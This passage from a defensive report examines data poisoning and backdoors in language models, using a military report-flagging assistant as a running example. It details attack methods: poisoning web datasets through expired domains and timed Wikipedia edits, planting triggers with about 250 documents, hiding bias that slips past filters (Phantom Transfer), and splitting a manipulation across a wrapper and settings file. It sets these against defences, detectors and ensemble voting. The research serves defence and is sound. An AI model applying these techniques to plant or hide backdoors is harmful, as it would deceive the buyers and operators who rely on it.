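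The largest test used a model that chooses which software tool to call. The 50,000 training examples were split into 500 parts of 100, and a copy of a one-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the vote choose a wrong tool. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On one GPU, however, a request took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running all 500 copies in parallel would restore the speed, but few organisations would want to pay for that much hardware.

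These guarantees are pessimistic, because they assume that a single bad example gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote. Ghitu and Wicker also tried an existing attack that poisoned a tenth of the data used to teach models which answers people prefer. A vote of 20 models can never be guaranteed against more than ten changes, so no guarantee covered this attack. Even so, voting cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7% in the case where it had worked best on a single model. An attacker who designed the poison to defeat a vote might do better. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the models themselves to calculate the worst case for changed labels, in an attempt to narrow the gap between theory and practice.

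All 500 copies started from the same base model, which is a more serious limitation for buyers. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so in the assistant's case it could cover the contractor's archive but not the commercial developer's model. Extending the guarantee to the base model would mean training hundreds of separate base models, each on a small fraction of the original data.

### When models fail together

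A buyer who licenses models from three suppliers cannot control what data they were trained on, so one poisoned source could change all three votes. The usual reason for comparing the models' answers is the hope that they make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined the same hope at NASA, where engineers were considering flight-control systems in which several separately written programs would vote.

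Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programs written for a task that fail on input $x$. Later researchers call this the input's difficulty. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs that the system will meet gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The squared mean is the probability of joint failure if failures were independent. The variance is the extra risk, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Programmers who never meet can still all mishandle the same rare case, so separate development doesn't make failures independent.

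The effect can be large. In each row of this table, a single model fails on 5% of inputs, and only the way the failures are spread differs:

| Where the models fail | Majority of three fails on | Majority of very many fails on |
|---|---|---|
| Every input is equally difficult | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| A fifth of inputs, where each model errs a quarter of the time | 3.1% | Almost 0% |
| A tenth of inputs, where each model errs half the time | 5% | 5% |
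| A twelfth of inputs, where each model errs 60% of the time | 5.4% | 8.3% |

The first figure is $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$. When all the failures fall on the same tenth of inputs, the vote on those inputs is wrong half the time, however many models are added. In the last row, most models are wrong on the difficult inputs, so adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

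Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of $\theta$, so they used distributions they thought plausible. In one, a single program failed on 0.02% of inputs. Using five programs reduced this rate about a hundredfold, but would have reduced it more than 100,000-fold if the programs had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five predicted under independence.

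Two features of their model may make it more pessimistic than a buyer's situation warrants. First, the formula describes programs picked at random from a population. A particular pair may do better than independence if the two fail on different inputs, which is a reason to choose models that differ. Second, they counted every wrong majority as a failure, even if the programs disagreed, because a flight computer may have nobody to ask, whereas the military network has a duty officer. If the officer reviewed every split vote in the third row of the table, they would have to read 7.5% of reports, and all three models would be wrong together on only 1.25%.

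Testing can reduce this benefit. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. Language models that developers improve against the same public tests might also become more alike, and researchers have found that such models often make the same mistakes.

A shared backdoor is the extreme case. If all three suppliers' models had learned the bridge trigger, $\theta$ would equal 1 for reports containing it, and the officer would have no split votes to review.

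### Combining updates from hostile sites

Federated learning usually averages the sites' updates into one model. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that a single hostile site can control any such average. If the site knows what the others will send, it can choose an update that cancels theirs and moves the model to any state.

Their alternative, called Krum, selects one site's update instead of averaging them all. With $n$ sites, of which up to $f$ may be hostile, it works as follows:

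1. For each update, the coordinator finds the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours to get a score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest.

Suppose five bases each propose a change to a single weight. Four honest bases send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a hostile one sends −10. The average is −1.2, so averaging moves the weight in the wrong direction. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then picks the update with the lowest score. Here it picks 1.1, which scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, while −10 scores about 235.

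The score must leave out distant updates because hostile sites can cooperate. If it counted distances to every other update, one hostile site could send a huge value that shifted the group's centre, and another could send an update at the new centre and have it chosen.

The proof requires $n > 2f + 2$, so tolerating one hostile site requires at least four honest ones. The three bases in the earlier example are too few. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts the rule to work whenever fewer than half the sites are hostile, which is the best possible limit. The adapted rule would tolerate one hostile base among three.

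Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest sites draw their data from the same source, so that their updates differ only by chance and lie close together. Real sites often have unlike data. A naval base and a desert airfield receive different reports, and their honest updates may point in quite different directions. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes the cost explicit for a slightly adapted Krum. If $\bar v$ is the average honest update and $s^2$ is the average squared distance of honest updates from it, then the chosen update $v$ satisfies

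$$\|v - \bar v\|^2 \le 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n - 2f}\right) s^2.$$

The multiplier is 8 with one hostile site in five and 66 with ten in 21. If the honest sites agree closely, $s^2$ is tiny and the error stays small even with a large multiplier. If they don't, the bound permits large errors even when only a few sites are hostile.

Attackers can exploit this spread by sending updates that are only slightly wrong. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives a small example for a related rule, the median. Three honest sites send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile sites send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which came from an honest site but moves the model the wrong way. The paper also shows that Krum can fail when honest updates vary widely and attackers who can see them send a small reversed copy of their average.

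Even where Krum's guarantee holds, it ensures only that the model keeps improving on the task as a whole, and a model can do that while learning a backdoor that affects very few inputs. Suppose the planted bridge reports sit in one base's archive. That base trains honestly on what it has, and most of its reports are genuine, so its update may look much like the others. Krum could select that update without violating any condition of the proof.

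### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a buyer who doesn't control training cannot always find a backdoor by examining the finished model. In the paper's setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key, which lets the trainer change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input very slightly. No efficient procedure can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one without the key.

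Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction defeats buyers who can only test the model, and it uses the same digital signatures that protect an assured pipeline. The trainer adds a small signature checker to the classifier. If a report contains map coordinates with many decimal places, for example, the trainer can replace the last digits, which nobody reads closely, with a valid signature of the rest of the report. The checker then reverses the classifier's answer. A tester would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, and even someone who has seen several doctored reports can't make a new one. The construction works for any classifier, assuming, as is basic in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But a buyer who could read the weights might notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

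The second construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who reads every weight, but only in much simpler models. These are networks with one hidden layer, in which training sets the first layer's weights at random and adjusts only the last layer's. The dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Adding the secret to an input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the network's answer. To detect the backdoor, a buyer would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. A similar construction, for networks with a different type of hidden unit, relies on another hardness assumption.

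In this attack, the trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An enclave's attestation that the right program ran would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the source of randomness. Further training does not reliably remove the backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rewrite any network, without changing its behaviour, so that the usual training method leaves its weights unchanged.

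How much of this applies to modern models is less clear. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof for readable weights needs a single layer drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended such proofs to deep networks that meet three conditions:

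- the first layer is random, stays fixed during training, and compresses its input;
- the remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The backdoor makes two different inputs look almost the same to the network, which might let a forbidden item pass as a permitted one. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, even a detector with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring smaller factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a limit of about 0.1, so the backdoor is well hidden but not perfectly, and more compression hides it better.

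Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a weakness, pointed out to them by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. Somebody without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the classifier more effectively than those made with the key. The backdoor is still invisible, but it gives its owner less of an advantage over people without the key than the original result suggested.

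For language models, the known proofs rely on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that reading its code reveals almost nothing beyond what the program does. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical, and even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs. No proof yet covers a language model trained in the ordinary way.

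The theorems also concern a malicious trainer, whereas in the running example the contractor is honest and the attacker controls only some reports. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in their strong sense, because existing statistical methods can pick up traces of them. So the proofs are no reason to stop looking for the bridge backdoor. But if the buyer distrusts the developer itself, a clean inspection is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

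### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove backdoors without first checking whether any are there, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. The basic idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 25, a user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for 17 + 40 and 25 − 40 instead. The program answers 57 and 85, and the user then asks it for 57 + 85, which gives 42. Each of the three questions looks random, so a fault at "17 + 25" doesn't matter. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, and repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

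The same trick can work on a purchased model if the correct answers follow a simple pattern. When they are close to a linear function, the buyer picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, queries the model at both, and extrapolates to that input. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the possible inputs, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect it. The buyer repeats this and takes the median of the results. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes more examples as variables are added. But the basic method magnifies ordinary errors by a factor roughly proportional to the number of variables.

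Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. For the decision trees, the buyer uses the suspect model only to identify which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from fresh, correctly labelled examples, which removes the attacker's choices from the final model.

These methods need no access to the weights, so they work even against backdoors that nobody can detect. They require the purchased model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can easily test. They also require the true answers to belong to the right family of functions, which the buyer generally has to assume.

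Other work suggests that no such method will cover every model. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. With unlimited computing power, defending against them is exactly as hard as learning the function. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is easier than learning, but still impossible for families of functions rich enough to support obfuscation. Large neural networks can probably express such functions.

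Nobody has shown that the urgency of a written report is close to a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. A contractor who wanted to clean the assistant by re-estimating it from fresh examples would also need reports with trustworthy labels, but the obvious source of labelled reports is the archive that was poisoned.

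## Experiments on poisoned data and on detecting it

To corrupt the report-flagging assistant, an attacker has to get false reports into the archive and plant enough of them to change what the model learns. Researchers have measured how hard both steps are. Because they knew exactly what they had planted, it is fairly easy to work out which checks in an assured data pipeline would have caught it.

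### Buying and editing parts of the web

The official guidance on poisoned web data relies largely on work that is nearly four years old. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker could alter a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), using ten datasets that list the addresses of images instead of storing them. An attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten by buying expired domains for $60 a year.

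The researchers bought six domains from each list and counted the requests for images without serving any. In six months they saw more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of one dataset and trained an image model on it. The model mislabelled the targeted picture 60% of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

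Hash checks stop this attack completely, but they discard a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images that one dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. The NSA and its partners advise curators to recheck their lists periodically and to remove or review anything that has changed, which for this dataset would mean more than half of the images still online. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers, but three large datasets published later did not include any.

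The 6.5% figure for Wikipedia is an estimate, because the researchers made no edits. They found that an attacker could usually predict to within about half an hour when Wikipedia's copying program would reach a given page. About a third of the edits that editors reversed had stayed up for more than an hour. Together, these findings suggest that an attacker could poison 6.5% of pages if nobody blocked their accounts, though somebody probably would. Even a small fraction of that would be far more than earlier poisoning attacks had needed.

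If Wikipedia held each copy for a day and applied trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, editors would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% within five minutes. Hashes don't help here. The contractor's archive has the same weakness as Wikipedia, but it has no crowd of volunteers looking for vandalism.

### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned hardly affects whether an attack works. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. A hundred documents never worked, but 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. Researchers used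 to express poisoning as a percentage, which made large models look fairly safe, because an attacker who needed 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set would have to supply 260 million tokens.

Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, but it would be of little use in a real attack because a duty officer would notice it at once. A filter that rejects text no person would write would probably have removed most of these documents, although the experiment did not include one.

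Other experiments in the same paper came closer to real harm. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on examples in which harmful requests were answered if they contained a trigger and refused otherwise. The model learned to do the same. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

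A small and roughly fixed number of examples can plant a harmful backdoor during fine-tuning, the stage at which the contractor uses the archive, so the contractor can't count on thousands of honest reports to dilute the false ones. The experiments do not show that a harmful backdoor planted in web text would survive everything a developer does afterwards. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They also tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

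### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases, someone who opened the right document could have seen that something was wrong. An experiment by Cloud and colleagues in 2025 took away even that chance. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who repeated it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
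2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

The effect, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning, seems to depend on a shared base model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect almost vanished when Cloud's team trained Alibaba's Qwen on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One explanation is that copies of the same network share accidental links between particular numbers and particular animals, which a different network lacks.

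Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in other ways. In the open models they tested, it appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. It disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student model, fine-tuned under a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that introduced it as Qwen. An attacker who doesn't control such details could hardly rely on the method.

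A filter that reads the lists of numbers will find nothing. Provenance is more useful because it matters which model produced the numbers. If a buyer's records identify the model behind each synthetic dataset, the buyer can refuse data from an unvetted model built on the same base model as the buyer's own.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues avoided the need for a shared base model by using ordinary text instead of numbers. They told a teacher model to write with warmth towards a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday requests as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that a keyword list or a second language model flagged for any trace of the target. The remaining examples look like harmless training data for short answers, such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

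Students from other model families still picked up the preference. The researchers then gave the defender unrealistic advantages. One defence filtered with a language model that was told the target, the method and the teacher. Another used a language model to rewrite every answer, and a third used a classifier trained on samples of the poison. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target when asked for its favourite in the relevant category. After training on clean data, it almost never named the target.

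| Target | Random tenth of data removed | Fully informed judge | Every answer rewritten | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Word counts and language-model judges caught every poisoned example in a test set with an odd trigger word, but none of them flagged more than 6% of the Phantom Transfer examples, roughly the rate at which they flag clean data. The paper describes even the strongest defences as giving only marginal reductions, which understates the effect of rewriting. Rewriting cut the rate at which models showed the planted preference by more than half for three of the four targets, though it made the result worse for the fourth, the United Kingdom. A clear preference remained in every case, and rewriting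 generally helped less with the full-sized GPT-4.1.

The main datasets contained only poisoned examples. When the researchers mixed in clean ones, the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues had found. An attacker would therefore need to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data. The contractor could identify suppliers in a position to do that by recording how much each source contributes, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends.

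Draganov and colleagues planted opinions rather than harmful actions. They made one opinion conditional, so that mentioning Reagan led models to favour Catholicism. An AI judge that read a model's answers to direct questions flagged something odd in every test of the unconditional preference, but also in 30% of tests on a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well on the conditional version. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished models with either kind of preference from a clean model.

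### An attack spread over two files

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, by Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), describes an attack that needs two components to act together. Deployed models usually run inside a wrapper, a program that formats the user's request, tidies the reply and reads a separate settings file. In the attack, the wrapper changes replies only if a hidden marker in its code agrees with coded values in the settings file, so the manipulation is hard to spot by examining one file at a time. Despite its name, the attack alters neither training data nor weights. Arif and colleagues tried it on 15 deployments of language and vision-language models.

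In the running example, such a wrapper could change "urgent" to "routine" after a genuine model gives the right answer. A check of the weights would pass, because the weights are genuine. But if the original publisher signs a manifest that also covers the wrapper and settings, an altered copy fails the check.

A signature does not help when the publisher is the attacker. But engineers can read a wrapper's code, unlike a model's weights, and they should be suspicious of code that checks hashes before deciding whether to change an answer. The attack also requires a secret key in the running system. The published files do not contain that key, so the attacker needs some influence over how the victim sets up the system, or a victim who installs the key unknowingly.

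### Finding backdoors in finished models

If the pipeline misses poisoned data, the buyer can still examine the trained model. In 2019 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, one of the largest tests of this approach. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Research teams wrote detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen, some clean and some with a backdoor. The tests began with image classifiers and eventually included language models.

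The teams settled on two main methods, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably pushes the model towards a suspicious answer. It takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach.

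The programme rated detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Trigger inversion achieved AUCs between 0.61 and 1.00, depending on the team and the type of model. Two teams reached 1.00 using trigger inversion in the language-model round of April 2024.

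Those perfect scores came from models whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the four best detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a similar test on question-answering models most detectors lost little accuracy. But an attacker might well accept an unreliable backdoor, because an assistant that missed half of all bridge emergencies would still do a great deal of damage.

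AUC also doesn't show how often a detector wrongly flags a clean model, which is the figure a buyer would most like to know. Reese and colleagues call false positives a persistent challenge. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors may mistake these for sabotage. Many detectors also overfitted to the models in one round and did worse elsewhere. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, raise a similar doubt about detectors that score well on standard benchmarks. TrojAI did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, and its researchers found no way to be certain that they had completely removed a backdoor.

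### Reconstructing the trigger

A newer scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples, and it works without retraining the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as needing no advance knowledge of the trigger or its effect. The scanner first gets the suspect model to generate text that may contain pieces of the poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it then looks for recurring strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's outputs and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word influences the others.

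AI News reports in *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose trigger produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of another six models, which had been trained to write insecure code when triggered.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. At 95% confidence, that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. Even a 2% rate would be a burden for a buyer who scanned 1,000 models, one of them with a backdoor, because the scan would also flag about 20 clean models.

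OffSeq points out in *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* that the scanner also needs the model's files. The contractor has the assistant's fine-tuned weights and could run the scanner, but a buyer who rents a model on the supplier's servers would have to rely on the supplier to run it.

The bridge backdoor's trigger is a fixed phrase, which suits the scanner, but "routine" is such a normal answer for this assistant that the phrase's effect might not stand out. Triggers that consist of a meaning instead of a phrase are probably harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step, on one backdoor,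 but the scanner's later steps have little to analyse if the samples contain nothing relevant. The scanner also offers no formal guarantee, which is unsurprising given the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable.

It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates than to find its trigger in advance. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input as the model runs. TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on 40 backdoored language models and got a median AUC of 0.993, but they used examples that contained the trigger, and buyers would not have such examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that scored above 0.99 even when the training examples did not include the trigger. However, researchers had built the backdoored models for these experiments, and an attacker who knew about a probe might train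 a backdoor to evade it.

### Which poisons the pipeline can reach

The experiments tested only some combinations of attack and defence, so several entries in this table are inferences from how each attack works.

| Poison | Hashes and signatures | Provenance records | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images swapped on expired domains | Stop it, if the curator recorded hashes before the swap | Identify the domain | May miss a plausible image |
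| False edits just before Wikipedia makes a copy | Miss it | Identify the edit and the account | Human review catches most, given a day |
| Documents that end in gibberish | Miss it | Identify the source | Probably catches most |
| Bridge reports with false labels | Miss it | Identify the accounts that filed them | Works only if somebody notices the wrong labels |
| Number lists from a biased teacher | Miss it | Identify the teacher | Misses it |
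| Phantom Transfer | Miss it | Identify the teacher and its share of the data | Misses nearly all of it |
| Altered wrapper and settings | Stop it, if an honest publisher signed both files | Show who changed the files | Does not apply |

Provenance does well in the table because nearly all data has an origin that can be recorded, but the record rarely shows that the data is bad. In most rows, it becomes useful only after an odd answer, a scan or an informant has given reason to suspect the data. It can prevent poisoning when the contractor restricts sources, for example by refusing synthetic data from unvetted models or limiting how much any one supplier may contribute.

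Such rules fail if the record is false. A supplier could use a biased teacher model to write the training examples, then sign a statement that human staff wrote them. The signature would pass verification, and in the Phantom Transfer experiments even a filter designed to find that specific poison missed almost all of it. Since neither provenance checks nor filtering would catch the problem, the contractor would have to find it in the trained model.

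## Experiments on relying on several models

If neither the data checks nor a scan of the weights finds the bridge backdoor, a second model might still expose it by giving a different answer. Engineers tested the same idea on ordinary software decades ago by running several separately written versions of a program and taking a vote.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a direct test of that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

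The individual versions were very reliable: six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Using programmers at different universities didn't help much. One version from the University of Virginia and one from the University of California, Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

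Several programmers had made mistakes in the same geometry. For example, more than one checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes this situation, in which some inputs are hard for everybody.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and some of his former students, who had been promoting the method, objected to the result. They said that the programs came from a casual process, with classroom programmers and too little testing, and that their own more disciplined experiments had found few shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also said the critics had counted identical faults in the code, when what matters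 is whether versions fail on the same inputs. Results from a NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had helped to run, also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in that argument, but their finding was narrower than is often assumed. They rejected calculating a system's reliability as if its versions failed independently, but they didn't conclude that voting is useless. In their own data, a single version failed on 0.07% of tests on average, and a vote of three failed on about 0.004%. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli added, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

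In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Having programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

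Voting removed the fault that only one program had but kept the fault that many shared, a difference those averages conceal. More than half of the single-program failures came from one bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and which any two sound programs can outvote. But many of the other faulty programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Nearly a third of the groups of three failed, most of them probably on the same 419 inputs, and no group failed more than 419 times.

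### The same mistakes in language models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards, using the multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance.

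Random picking is a generous baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The differences between pairs are more useful to a buyer:

- Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 2 on HELM.
- Two models with the same architecture agreed more often by 8 points on Hugging Face's leaderboard. HELM's data didn't record architecture consistently.
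- Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than an average pair, by about 5 points on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 13 on HELM.

On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than supplier in whether models made similar errors. A buyer who licenses the best model from each of three companies may therefore get three models that make similar errors. Kim and colleagues also compared how 20 models scored job applicants' CVs, and found that those errors were correlated too.

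The report-flagging assistant has only two labels, so two models that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure is therefore how often models are wrong together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 current models from 21 suppliers and found 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) that every model got wrong. With so few such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3%, so testing models two at a time can make a large group look safer than it is.

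Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. If $k$ models have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the figure above $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these "errors" are really minority opinions. But the figure was also about two on a separate test of which of two answers is better.

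A majority vote among several models often does no better than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models, five of them from one family, that answer questions about pictures. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was usually right but the majority was wrong, largely because related models made the same mistake.

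| Test | Models | Best single model | Vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
| Questions about pictures (*Hidden Clones*) | 17 | 86.3% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

Comparing the vote with the best single model is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until somebody has marked the answers. On Colombian law the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was about 75%. A buyer who can't run a good test of their own would probably do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

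The choice of models matters more than the number. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models of mixed quality, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on a hard test, because weaker models outvoted the strong one. Among models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 3 points. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to pick good groups in advance. They estimated how similar two models' answers were in structure by measuring how well a file-compression program could compress them together. Under majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their dissimilar answers gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, which is a worthwhile gain if the buyer is already running five models.

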